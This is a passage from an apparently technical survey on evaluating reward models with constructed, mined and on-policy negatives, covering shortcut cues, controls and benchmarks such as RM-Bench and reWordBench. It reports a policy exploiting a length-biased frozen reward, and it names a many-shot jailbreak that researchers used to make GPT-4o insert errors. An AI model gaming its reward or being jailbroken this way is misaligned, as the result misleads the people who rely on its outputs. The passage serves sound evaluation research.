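Wiliński and colleagues then used the PARED reward for best-of-16 selection from GPT-OSS-20B. A language model judge compared the highest-scoring response with a random one from the same 16, on 400 prompts for children and 400 for adults. The judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses in 142 of the 800 comparisons, which the researchers counted as ties and excluded. The selected response won 58.2% of the remaining comparisons (95% interval 54.4% to 61.9%). It won 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult interval includes 50%. Counting each tie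 as half a win lowers the overall rate to 56.8%.

An AUROC near 0.9 thus came with only a modest gain in selection. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. Another possible explanation is that cues to which model wrote a response help separate GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B but are of little use when GPT-OSS-20B wrote every candidate. A tester could check the first explanation by having the judge pick the best of the 16 directly. If that pick beat a random candidate by a wide margin, lack of variety would not explain the small gain.

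Li and colleagues report a case in which author style did more harm than inflating a result. They trained a small linear scoring layer on a frozen vision-language model, normally with human-written captions as positives and edited copies as negatives. In two further runs, they used captions written by the policy.

| Preferred caption | Rejected caption | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
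| Human-written | The policy's caption for the same image | 0.360 |
| The policy's caption | The same caption with an edit | 0.689 |

Multimodal RewardBench consists of pairs of responses to questions about images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. An accuracy of 0.360 means that the scorer learned a systematic but misleading pattern, since reversing every decision would give 0.640. According to Li and colleagues, the scorer learned to tell a human author from a model. On a benchmark where models wrote both responses, that pattern favors the wrong response more often than the correct one.

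The same scorer also picked worse captions than random choice did. On average across four combinations of captioning task and policy, 42.3% of the captions it chose from 16 candidates named an object that was not in the picture, compared with 39.1% for random choice. Model-written negatives look more realistic than string edits, but they can be worse when the positives are human-written. A test set of human captions against policy captions would probably have given this scorer a high accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues guard against the same fault in R-AIRL by putting both writing styles into both classes.

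Mathematics benchmarks have had this problem too. According to *AceMath* (2024), RewardBench pairs a correct human-written solution with an incorrect one by GPT-4, and accuracy on it has passed 95%. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, criticise this design because the correct and incorrect solutions differ in form. People often skip steps that a model would write out. Their benchmark, RewardMATH, replaces the human solution with a GPT-4 rewrite and compares it with nine wrong solutions from various models. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, and most reach about 30% or less.

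The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on RewardBench and 10% on RewardMATH. But the number of candidates can't account for the whole drop. A reward model that ranked the correct solution higher in 95% of single comparisons would rank it above all nine wrong solutions $0.95^9\approx63\%$ of the time if its errors were independent, and more often if they clustered on the same problems. The wrong solutions also come from different models, so the rest of the drop does not measure the effect of human style alone. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by drawing one of the nine wrong solutions at random for each of the 483 problems, which restores a 50% baseline.

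According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, one of the best reward models on RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that ranked last on RewardBench.

### Length

The human solutions in RewardBench's mathematics set consistently have fewer steps than the wrong ones, so a function that prefers the solution with fewer steps would do well on this set. Corruption can unintentionally create a similar cue. Li and colleagues measured the length of their edited captions relative to the originals.

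| Edit | Share of the negatives | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, number, size or spatial word | 65% | 1.00 |
| Replace the end with another caption's | 17% | 0.82 |
| Reorder the sentences and drop some | 10% | 0.69 |
| Use another image's caption | 8% | 1.10 |

On average, the negatives were only about 5% shorter than the originals, but one type of edit removed almost a third of the text.

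Keeping length the same within each pair doesn't stop a reward model trained on these negatives from learning to score by length, because the training loss also compares each caption with edited versions of other captions, which differ in length. On a part of Multimodal RewardBench that depends heavily on length, the scorer reached 0.998 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone but only 0.187 with an 8-billion-parameter one, after the same training procedure. In a related set of runs with the same recipe for negatives, the scorer with the smaller backbone favoured short responses (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length), while the one with the larger backbone favoured long responses (+0.44).

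PARED shows what can happen when a policy trains on a reward with such a preference. On unseen responses, a version of the reward based only on length and topic correlated with length at 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children. In a separate run with all eight features, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, froze it, and trained a policy against it that had already learned from the demonstrations. The policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, AUROC had fallen to 0.076, so a random demonstration outscored a random policy response less than 8% of the time.

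When the classifier was instead refitted throughout training on the policy's latest outputs, responses grew only to 648 tokens. The resulting policy beat the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen classifier. Using a frozen classifier without the length feature also worked, with a win rate of 83.7%. The problem therefore came from combining a length feature with a fixed reward.

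### Topic mismatch

A response taken from another prompt usually differs from the right one in subject as well as in quality. Li and colleagues use a small model to show why such negatives teach nothing about correctness. Describe each caption by its topic $t$ and by whether it is correct, $c$. Let $p_x(t)$ be the distribution of topics for image $x$, $p(t)$ the distribution over all images, and $b(c)$ the share of captions that are correct or incorrect, which is the same for every topic. If the negatives are captions of other images, the best score is

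$$\log\frac{p_x(t)\,b(c)}{p(t)\,b(c)}=\log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)}$$

plus a constant. The term for correctness cancels, so a correct and an incorrect caption on the same topic get the same score. If each negative is instead an edit that reverses correctness and keeps the topic, the optimal gap between a correct and an incorrect caption is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the share of the original captions that are correct. With $\eta=0.8$ the gap is about 1.39, so this works even when a fifth of the positives are wrong.

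The experiments partly support this. A reward model trained only with captions from other images as negatives reached 99% accuracy on its training task but scored 0.559 on Multimodal RewardBench, below the untrained base model. Negatives made by editing the correct caption gave a slightly better score of 0.582. Real captions vary in length and style as well as topic, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the failure to those cues.

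Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found a clearer difference in a related task. They trained an encoder, not a reward model, to judge whether two answers to a question agree, and used disagreement among a model's sampled answers to predict that the model was wrong. AUROC was 0.679 without training, 0.705 after training with negatives from other questions, and 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question. In a separate check, an off-the-shelf encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other stated a different key fact, so answers on the same topic can score as similar even when they disagree.

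### Fluency and the Shuffle Test

Damaged text is often less fluent than the original, and the damage can leave recognisable traces, such as the 10.41722 students in Misra and colleagues' edited solutions. Researchers who study coherence faced this problem long before reward models were common. In the Shuffle Test, which Barzilay and Lapata introduced in 2008, a program has to tell an original article from a copy with its sentences in random order. For more than a decade, researchers trained increasingly large models on shuffled articles and reported rising accuracy.

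In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose language model, on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the model reached 97.8% accuracy, the highest so far. They argued that the model had most likely learned to recognise shuffling, which is a narrower ability than judging coherence. They proposed barring models from training on shuffled text before the test.

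Laban and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model not trained on the task, to tell original texts from copies with their sentences shuffled. They picked whichever version GPT-2 assigned a higher probability, which gave an average accuracy of 94.5% across news articles, legislation and Reddit stories. They then made the negatives harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling single sentences can break up to 19 transitions, while shuffling blocks of five can break at most 3.

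| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 97.5 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-2, news | 95.3 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-2, legislation | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2, Reddit | 89.5 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-2, average | 94.5 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.9 |

GPT-2's average accuracy falls to 77.9%, while people's stays at 93% or more. But people took the test only on news articles, where GPT-2 lost 10 points. Most of the drop in GPT-2's average comes from Reddit stories, on which nobody measured human accuracy. Some of those stories may read equally well with their blocks in another order. On the news articles, people's accuracy suggests that the labels stayed correct as the cue grew weaker. A tester who shuffles reasoning steps can vary the block size in the same way.

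### Scoring without the prompt

Evaluators can test for each of these shortcuts directly. The first control is to rerun the reward model on every demonstration and negative without the prompt and calculate pairwise accuracy as before.

What a reward model's accuracy without the prompt means depends on the corruption. If a negative contains a false equation, the model can detect it from the response alone, so high accuracy is no cause for concern. If the response is wrong only in relation to the prompt, accuracy should fall to about 50%, and anything well above that points to a cue in the wording. For wrong-prompt negatives, a tester can guarantee this baseline by grouping tasks in twos and swapping their responses. Each response then appears once as a demonstration and once as a negative, so a reward model that ignores the prompt gets exactly one of the two comparisons in each group right,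 unless it gives both responses the same score.

Xu and colleagues also removed the question in best-of-N selection with three reward models larger than the small one described earlier. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for these three models.

| Reward model and N | Right question | No question | Another problem's question | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
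| Llama 8B, scoring outcomes, N = 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B, scoring steps, N = 8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 24.8 |

Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge consistency more than correctness, but there is another possible explanation. A written solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so a reward model can often reconstruct the question, and many mistakes are visible in the working. The column for another problem's question shows that the reward models do use the question when they have one, since a wrong question removed nearly all of the gain, or more than all of it. The safer conclusion is that solutions sampled for one question seldom force a reward model to use it. The recalculated edits described earlier are better suited to testing whether it does.

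For captions, the equivalent control is to hide the image and score the text alone. If a text-only scorer finds the true caption, the negatives are implausible as sentences, and high accuracy doesn't show that a model compared the caption with the image. Hsieh and colleagues built *SugarCrepe* (2023) to replace earlier caption benchmarks that they called hackable.

### Predicting the label from length or likelihood

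The length control needs no reward model. It counts the words or steps in each response, uses half of the pairs to determine whether the shorter or the longer response is more often the demonstration, and applies that rule to the other half. An accuracy near 50% means that a simple rule based on length gives little information about which response is better.

When the rule does well, the tester should report the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs where the rule is right and pairs where it is wrong. Suppose the demonstration is shorter in 850 of 1,000 pairs, and a reward model ranks 97% of those pairs correctly but only 37% of the other 150, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but the average of the two groups' accuracies is 67%. Benchmarks that control for style apply the same idea to formatting. In *RM-Bench* (2024), most reward models did no better than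 guessing when style favoured the wrong response.

To test for fluency, calculate the average log-probability of each response under an ordinary language model,

$$\ell(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and pick the response with the higher value. The language model must not have trained on corrupted text. If this rule matches the reward model's accuracy, the test gives no evidence that the reward model can do more than recognise probable text. It doesn't prove that the reward model uses a shortcut, because a capable language model also finds false statements less probable, such as 6 × 4 = 26.

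One language model is not enough for this control. On news articles in the Shuffle Test, Laban and colleagues found that the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 91.2%, while the smallest version scored only 47.2% and a larger one scored 73.2%. A tester who tried only the smallest would have concluded that the negatives had no fluency cues.

### Matching the generator

The simplest way to remove differences in author style is to have the same author write both the positive and negative examples. A tester can corrupt correct outputs from a single model, or have one model rewrite both the human demonstrations and the negatives. After rewriting, the tester needs to recheck the labels, because the model may have fixed the error in a negative. RewardMATH only partly removes these differences, because GPT-4 rewrites the correct solutions but other models write many of the wrong ones.

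A fall in accuracy after matching is hard to interpret by itself, as the PARED control showed. The tester can get a clearer answer by adding pairs with a correct model solution and a corrupted human one to the pairs with a correct human solution and an incorrect model one. A reward model that judges correctness should do about equally well on both sets if the errors are equally difficult, but one that scores human writing higher will do well on the first set, where the human solution is correct, and badly on the second.

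When quality has no clear definition, raters can score the responses first. The tester then calculates AUROC by comparing only demonstrations and negatives that received the same rating. If the ratings are accurate, quality can't separate them, so an AUROC well above 0.5 suggests that the model is using some other cue.

### Holding out whole types of corruption

The remedy for tests that reuse the training edits is to leave one type of edit out of training and test only on that type. Related edits should be left out together, because flipping a sign and shifting a number can both produce an equation whose sides are not equal. Laban and colleagues' rule against training on shuffled text is a strict version of this control.

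The held-out type may simply be harder than the others, so comparing accuracy across types is misleading. A fairer comparison keeps the test fixed and trains two reward models, one with the type and one without it:

$$\text{benefit of familiarity}=a_{\text{included}}-a_{\text{held out}}.$$

If a reward model detects 95% of shuffled solutions when trained on shuffles and 60% when trained without them, the 35-point difference comes from training on that edit. The two training sets should be the same size, so that less data doesn't explain the second model's lower score. Testers who didn't train the reward model often can't find out which corruptions were in its training data. The best substitute for this comparison is then to test the model on a new kind of edit.

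### Adding edits that do no harm

A reward model that penalizes any sign of editing would pass several of the controls above. A tester can catch it by making a second set of edits that resemble the corruptions but keep the response correct. In the shop solution, a program might change 6 × 4 = 24 to 4 × 6 = 24, or put the notebooks before the pens. A good reward model should score the original and the harmless edit about equally, and prefer the original in roughly half of the pairs. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, tests how robust reward models are by using transformations that preserve either the meaning of an input or the correct ranking.

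Li and colleagues ran this control on image captions. At least 93% of the time, two of their trained scorers and an untrained rule based on log-likelihood each ranked the original caption above a version with one error. The three methods' rankings differed widely when the edit kept the caption true.

| Scorer | Prefers the original to a false edit | Prefers the original to a true edit |
|---|---|---|
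| Trained, 2 billion parameters | at least 93% | 51.2% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | at least 93% | 29.1% |
| Log-likelihood, untrained | at least 93% | 91% |

The log-likelihood rule preferred the original almost as often when the edit was harmless as when it introduced an error, so most of its apparent ability to find errors was a preference for unedited text. The smaller trained scorer correctly showed little preference between two true versions. The larger one preferred the edited version in 71% of these pairs, so it was not penalising edits in general, but its scores still depended on something other than truth. The three would have looked much the same if they had been tested only on false edits.

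## Finding and building hard negatives

Removing shortcuts makes a test fairer, but it doesn't make the negatives hard. An answer to the wrong question is easy to spot even if its length and style match the demonstration. Testers can build a hard negative by changing only one important thing in a good response. They can also search a large collection of wrong responses for those that reward models score highly.

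### Changing one thing that matters

Suppose a tester edits the shop solution by rewriting step 2 as "The notebooks bring in 6 × 3 = 18 dollars", changing step 3 to 24 + 18 = 42, and giving 42 as the answer. The edited solution has the same length, layout and wording as the original. As with other recalculated edits, a reward model can find the error only by checking the solution against the question.

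The error also has to affect the answer's quality in a way that matters. If an answer about the causes of a war misspells a general's name, judges may disagree about how much that matters, and the pair has no clear label. The tester should change a claim that the answer depends on, revise the rest of the answer to follow from the changed claim, and compare the two versions for length and format. A verifier or a person then confirms that the original is right and the edited version is wrong.

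Changing one word can be enough to make a hard negative. In an example from *RM-Bench*, a correct sentence explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It scored a longer sentence with the same mistake higher than both, at 4.66.

### How RM-Bench inserts errors and varies style

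The benchmark has 1,327 items, and the source of the wrong response depends on the subject.

| Subject | Items | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's correct answer with factual errors added |
| Mathematics | 529 | Another GPT-4o attempt at the same problem |
| Code | 228 | Another GPT-4o attempt at the same problem |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | A refusal by GPT-4o under an over-cautious instruction |
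| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | A compliant answer by an uncensored Llama model |

Only the chat negatives, about a tenth of the total, are edits of the correct response. The researchers used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt filled with examples of the unwanted behaviour, to make GPT-4o add the errors. Annotators then checked that the original was correct and that the error was present. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o responses per problem and kept one that passed the answer check or unit tests and one that failed. These two responses come from the same model but can solve the problem in completely different ways. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and another model wrote the unsafe answers, so the pairs differ in both model and content.

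GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The researchers had it remove the formatting from each response to make a plain version, and then summarise that to make a short one. With three versions of the correct response and three of the wrong one, each item gives nine comparisons:

- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
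- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

The short chat responses average 40 tokens. A summary that brief could leave out the sentence with the error, so the labels on these rewrites also need to be rechecked.

The lengths match closely in mathematics, where plain correct responses average 500 tokens and wrong ones 504. In chat, correct responses average 351 tokens and wrong ones 406, so a preference for short answers would help a reward model a little even on the Normal split.

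### Results, old and new

When *RM-Bench* appeared in 2024, the model with the best average was right on 46.6% of Hard comparisons overall, but on only 28.4% of those in mathematics and 30.7% of those in code. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores for a newer series of models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
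|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The best model scores only 3.4 points lower when the wrong response has the more elaborate style than when the two styles match. The top models have therefore nearly solved the benchmark, but some recent models have not. The two V2 models without the "40M" suffix trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, yet the one built on Qwen3-8B scores 16 points lower than the other on the Hard split. *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, reports an overall score of 91.5 with Qwen3.5-27B and 84.2 with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

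The Hard score means little by itself. SOLAR beat every other model in the 2024 top 20 on that split, but it scored higher on Hard than on Easy, which suggests a preference for plainer responses. A function that always picked the plainer response would get 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy without evaluating any content.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports a similar trade-off from a training experiment that reweighted the training pairs to make a reward model better on the Hard split and worse on the Easy one. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy and from 70.6% to 69.1% on Normal. The reward model lost much of its preference for elaborate responses but was no better at recognising correct ones when the styles matched.

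It also got much worse on harmless requests that sound alarming, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to training pairs in which a long answer beats a short refusal. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs, and limiting that reduction recovered about two thirds of the drop. With separate targets for each subject, the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, but overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Because *RM-Bench* was both the target and the measure, these gains are weaker evidence of improvement on other tests. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first set of weights and 4.3 with the second.

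### Mining wrong responses that score highly

An editor can only insert errors that somebody thought of. Mining starts from wrong responses that already exist and uses reward models to find the troublesome ones:

1. Sample many responses to each task, say 64, preferably from more than one policy.
2. Run a verifier on them and keep those that it marks wrong.
3. Score the remaining responses with a pool of several reward models.
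4. Within each task, rank the responses under each reward model and average the ranks.
5. Keep the one or two responses with the best average rank, and pair them with the task's demonstration.
6. Check the labels again, and record which reward models were in the pool.

A pool of reward models is better than a single one because a response that misleads several models is more likely to be hard for others. Averaging the models' ranks instead of their raw scores stops a model with a wide range of scores from dominating the selection. The limit per task stops a few confusing tasks from filling the test set. Tasks that the policies always solve drop out because they supply no wrong responses.

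Mining can also start from known mistakes. To choose new training data, Liu and colleagues ran their reward model on pairs with human-checked labels and searched an unchecked pool for similar pairs. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct preference, they retrieved up to

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

similar pairs. A mistake brings in eight, a correct but unsure judgement at $p=0.6$ brings in four, and a confident one at $p=0.9$ brings in one. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. A tester could use the same search to turn a handful of known failures into a larger set.

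### REFORM: steering the text towards failure

Sampling finds only the responses that the policy happens to generate. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own score to guide generation. To be a useful failure, a response must clearly belong to the good or the bad class, and its score must contradict that class.

To produce bad responses with high scores, they train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step they take its five most probable next tokens, the set $V_5$, and choose

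$$y_i=\arg\max_{v\in V_5}\Big[r(x,y_{<i},v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the text so far with token $v$ added, $\pi^-$ is the badly trained policy, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to fluency. To find good responses with low scores, a normally trained policy generates the text and the search favors tokens that lower the reward. The reward model was built to score finished responses, so its score for a partial one is an approximation.

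This search was better at finding good responses with low scores than bad responses with high scores, which are the hard negatives. On bad responses, it did only about as well as random edits and prompting a language model to vary named attributes. When the search considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more failures but produced less readable text.

The labels also need checking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal personal data. The reward model gives 6.03 to a misspelt answer that recommends malware and 3.38 to the preferred answer. But the preferred answer also recommends malware, along with phishing, so the pair is weak evidence that the model scored a bad response above a good one. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini, a language model, check whether altered responses still belonged to their class.

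They then used the search to improve the reward model. They made altered versions of the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the model, labeled the new pairs correctly, and retrained from scratch. The new pairs added about 10% to each training set.

| Data set | Pairs before | Pairs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
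| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each accuracy was measured on 512 ordinary test pairs, so the declines amount to three and nine pairs. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when harmful text contained padding, repetition, odd capitals or misspellings. The models had to be retrained from scratch. When the researchers only fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails model on the new examples, its accuracy fell to 51.51%, barely above guessing.

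### reWordBench: edits that should change nothing

Tests that use hard negatives also need harmless edits, to catch a reward model that simply penalises altered text. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 kinds of harmless edit to items from RewardBench. They usually made the same change to both responses in a pair, so that any loss of style would affect both.

The edits fall into three groups. Some use fixed templates, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The rest apply to only one subject, such as adding comments to code. The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after selected edits for two of the ten reward models. The first model scores each response separately, and the second is a language model that compares the two responses.

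| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Paraphrase | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| Replace letters with lookalikes | 0.90 → 0.59 | 0.92 → 0.59 |
| Swap the format of the final answers | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.97 → 0.83 |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
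| Comment "bad" on the right program, "good" on the wrong one | 0.93 → 0.22 | 0.99 → 0.42 |

In RewardBench, correct mathematics solutions always put the final answer in a box, while wrong ones put it under a heading, so a reward model can use the format as a shortcut. Swapping the formats without changing the mathematics lowered the first model's score by 22 points, but the score of another reward model, internlm2-20b-reward, rose from 0.94 to 0.95.

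The code comments are a harsher test. They don't affect what a program does, but when they contradict the truth, both models' accuracy drops below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When both programs have the same comment, neither model's accuracy falls. The edits also changed the ranking of the reward models. Among the seven that score responses separately, the one that was most accurate before the edits lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

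Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked only a few by hand, so some of the 16-point drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

Stability isn't enough either, since a function that scored only the topic would give the same score regardless of typos or factual errors. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model normally and another with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. On safety items, the edits lowered accuracy by an average of 9.2 points for the first model and 5.8 for the second. But the second model was also less accurate on the edited items, at 73.1% compared with 75.3%. Its accuracy fell less mainly because it was lower before the edits, at 78.9% compared with 84.6%.

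A tester can combine both requirements by grouping each demonstration with one harmless edit and one hard negative. The reward model passes only if both correct versions outscore the negative. Random scores pass a third of the time. A detector of edited text always puts the original first but ranks the two edited versions at random, so it passes half the time. A function that scores only the topic gives all three the same score and never passes if ties count as errors.

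### When the wrong response is right

A serious weakness of mining is that it can't distinguish an ideal hard negative from a correct response that the verifier has marked wrong. An answer checker might reject 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2, or the reference itself may be wrong. Good reward models will score such a response highly, so the miner will keep it.

Suppose a verifier has marked 10,000 responses wrong and 2% of them are actually right. Mining keeps 50% of the right ones and 4% of the truly wrong ones. That leaves 100 right responses and 392 wrong ones, so the mislabelled share is

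$$\frac{0.02\times0.50}{0.02\times0.50+0.98\times0.04}=\frac{0.0100}{0.0492}\approx 20.3\%.$$

Mining has raised the error rate from one in 50 to one in five, and better reward models would raise it further. If they improve until mining keeps 80% of the right responses and only 1% of the wrong ones, 62% of the mined set is mislabelled.

These labels limit the accuracy of even a perfect reward model. A model that scores only correctness ranks all 392 valid pairs properly and ties on the other 100, where both responses are right. Its accuracy is 79.7% (392/492) if ties count as errors and 89.8% if they count as half correct.

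A worse reward model can beat that. Imagine one that gets 95% of the valid pairs right but always prefers the expert's writing style when both responses are correct. It gets credit for all 100 mislabelled pairs and scores

$$\frac{0.95\times392+100}{492}\approx96.0\%.$$

Past a certain point, a higher score on this test is therefore a warning.

Researchers who build search engines know this problem well. As negatives, they use documents that rank highly for a query but aren't labeled relevant, and many of these turn out to be relevant. Some researchers skip the top-ranked documents. *ItColBERT* (2026), which presents an Italian search model, discarded the first five hits for each query before sampling negatives. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that skipping the first ten worked best for one of the mining methods it compared. The survey *Negative Sampling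 Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a more precise remedy, in which a slower, more accurate model rescores the mined documents and filters out those that are probably relevant.

Skipping the top-ranked responses is reasonable in training, where losing a few good examples does little harm. In a test, it removes the cases that mining was meant to find, so checking the labels is better. In the example above, a second check that catches 90% of the mislabelled responses and wrongly discards 5% of the others would leave 10 mislabelled responses and about 372 correctly labelled ones, cutting the mislabelled share to 2.6%. The second check must not share the first one's mistakes, so running the same answer checker again does not help. Mining also makes human review practical, because people have to read 492 responses instead of 10,000.

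Evidence suggests that disputed labels are often wrong. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million preference pairs whose labels had failed their checks, then reversed the labels and added pairs from this pool to the training data. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%, and accuracy on the Hard split of *RM-Bench* rose from 86.5% to 93.5%. If most of the original labels had been right, training on the reversed ones would probably have lowered accuracy.

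### Keeping the miners out of the test

A reward model can't get a fair score on negatives that were selected using it. Suppose reward models A and B each rank 10% of wrong responses above the demonstration, and their mistakes are independent. If a tester keeps only the wrong responses that A ranks above the demonstration, A scores 0% on the resulting set and B scores 90%, although the two models are equally good. Selecting negatives with a pool of reward models spreads this penalty across the pool but doesn't remove it.

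Mining also lowers the scores of models related to the miners. If a third model, equally accurate overall, shares half of A's mistakes, it scores 50%. This is a practical problem because many public reward models are closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. Testers should therefore use miners whose base models and training data differ from those of the tested models, and leave the miners out of the final ranking.

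The same bias can make a repaired reward model look better than it is. If a developer mines a model's failures and retrains it, the old version scores zero on those failures because they were selected for being failures, so almost any change will look like progress. Pathmanathan and Huang avoided this by measuring robustness with separate edits written by another language model.

### Does a mined set represent anything?

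Accuracy on a random sample of a policy's wrong outputs estimates how well the reward model will do on other wrong outputs from that policy. A mined set doesn't represent a definite population in this way, because its contents depend on which policies wrote the responses, which reward models ranked them and how many the tester kept. Accuracy of 60% on a mined set therefore doesn't mean that the reward model fails on 40% of the errors it encounters in use.

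Mining can also narrow the range of errors. *ItColBERT*'s negatives came from 50,000 queries and 200,000 documents, all from the one data set on which the model was already strongest. Training on them did not clearly improve results on the benchmark the developers cared about, and results on two other groups of benchmarks got significantly worse. A reward-model test mined from one kind of task would cover a similarly narrow range of errors.

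Guided search produces responses further from the policy's ordinary outputs. A 50-token response has a probability of about $10^{-65}$ if the policy gives each chosen token a probability of 5%, and about $10^{-15}$ if it gives each one 50%. Any particular long text is improbable, but ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce a response of the first kind.

The case for mining is that reward models don't meet their policy's errors at random either. Under best-of-N selection, a rare error can become common if it scores well. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs contain an error that always gets the top score. With 64 samples, the chance that at least one contains it is

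$$1-0.99^{64}\approx47\%,$$

and the user receives the faulty response in nearly half of all cases. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain about one example of this error, whereas mining would probably find many. This argument is strongest when the reward models in the pool have the same weaknesses as the one that will do the selecting, which is in tension with keeping miners and tested models apart.

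Mined negatives are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often a reward model fails. For an estimate, the tester can keep a random sample of the responses that mining passed over and weight the two parts by their true shares. If a reward model is right on 60% of the hardest 4% of wrong responses and on 98% of the rest, its accuracy over all of them is

$$0.04\times0.60+0.96\times0.98\approx96.5\%.$$

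## Negatives taken from what policies actually produce

On-policy negatives are mistakes a policy actually made, so a tester doesn't need to ask whether they are realistic. But someone still has to decide which outputs are wrong, and that usually takes more work than corrupting a demonstration.

### Sampling and comparing within each prompt

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training the reward model.
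2. Sample K outputs per prompt from the policy that the reward model will train or select from.
3. Have a verifier or people label each output right or wrong.
4. Score every output with the reward model.
5. Within each prompt, compare every right output with every wrong one, and average the results over prompts.
6. Sample and label again whenever the policy has changed substantially.

If $c$ of the $K$ outputs for prompt $x$ are right, the prompt supplies $c(K-c)$ comparisons, and its accuracy is

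$$a_x=\frac{1}{c\,(K-c)}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i>s_j\big].$$

A prompt with five right and three wrong outputs gives 15 comparisons, and a reward model that orders 12 of them correctly scores 0.8 on that prompt. Averaging these scores over prompts gives each prompt equal weight. Pooling all the comparisons would give a prompt with four right outputs out of eight (16 comparisons) more than twice the weight of a prompt with seven right outputs out of eight (7 comparisons).

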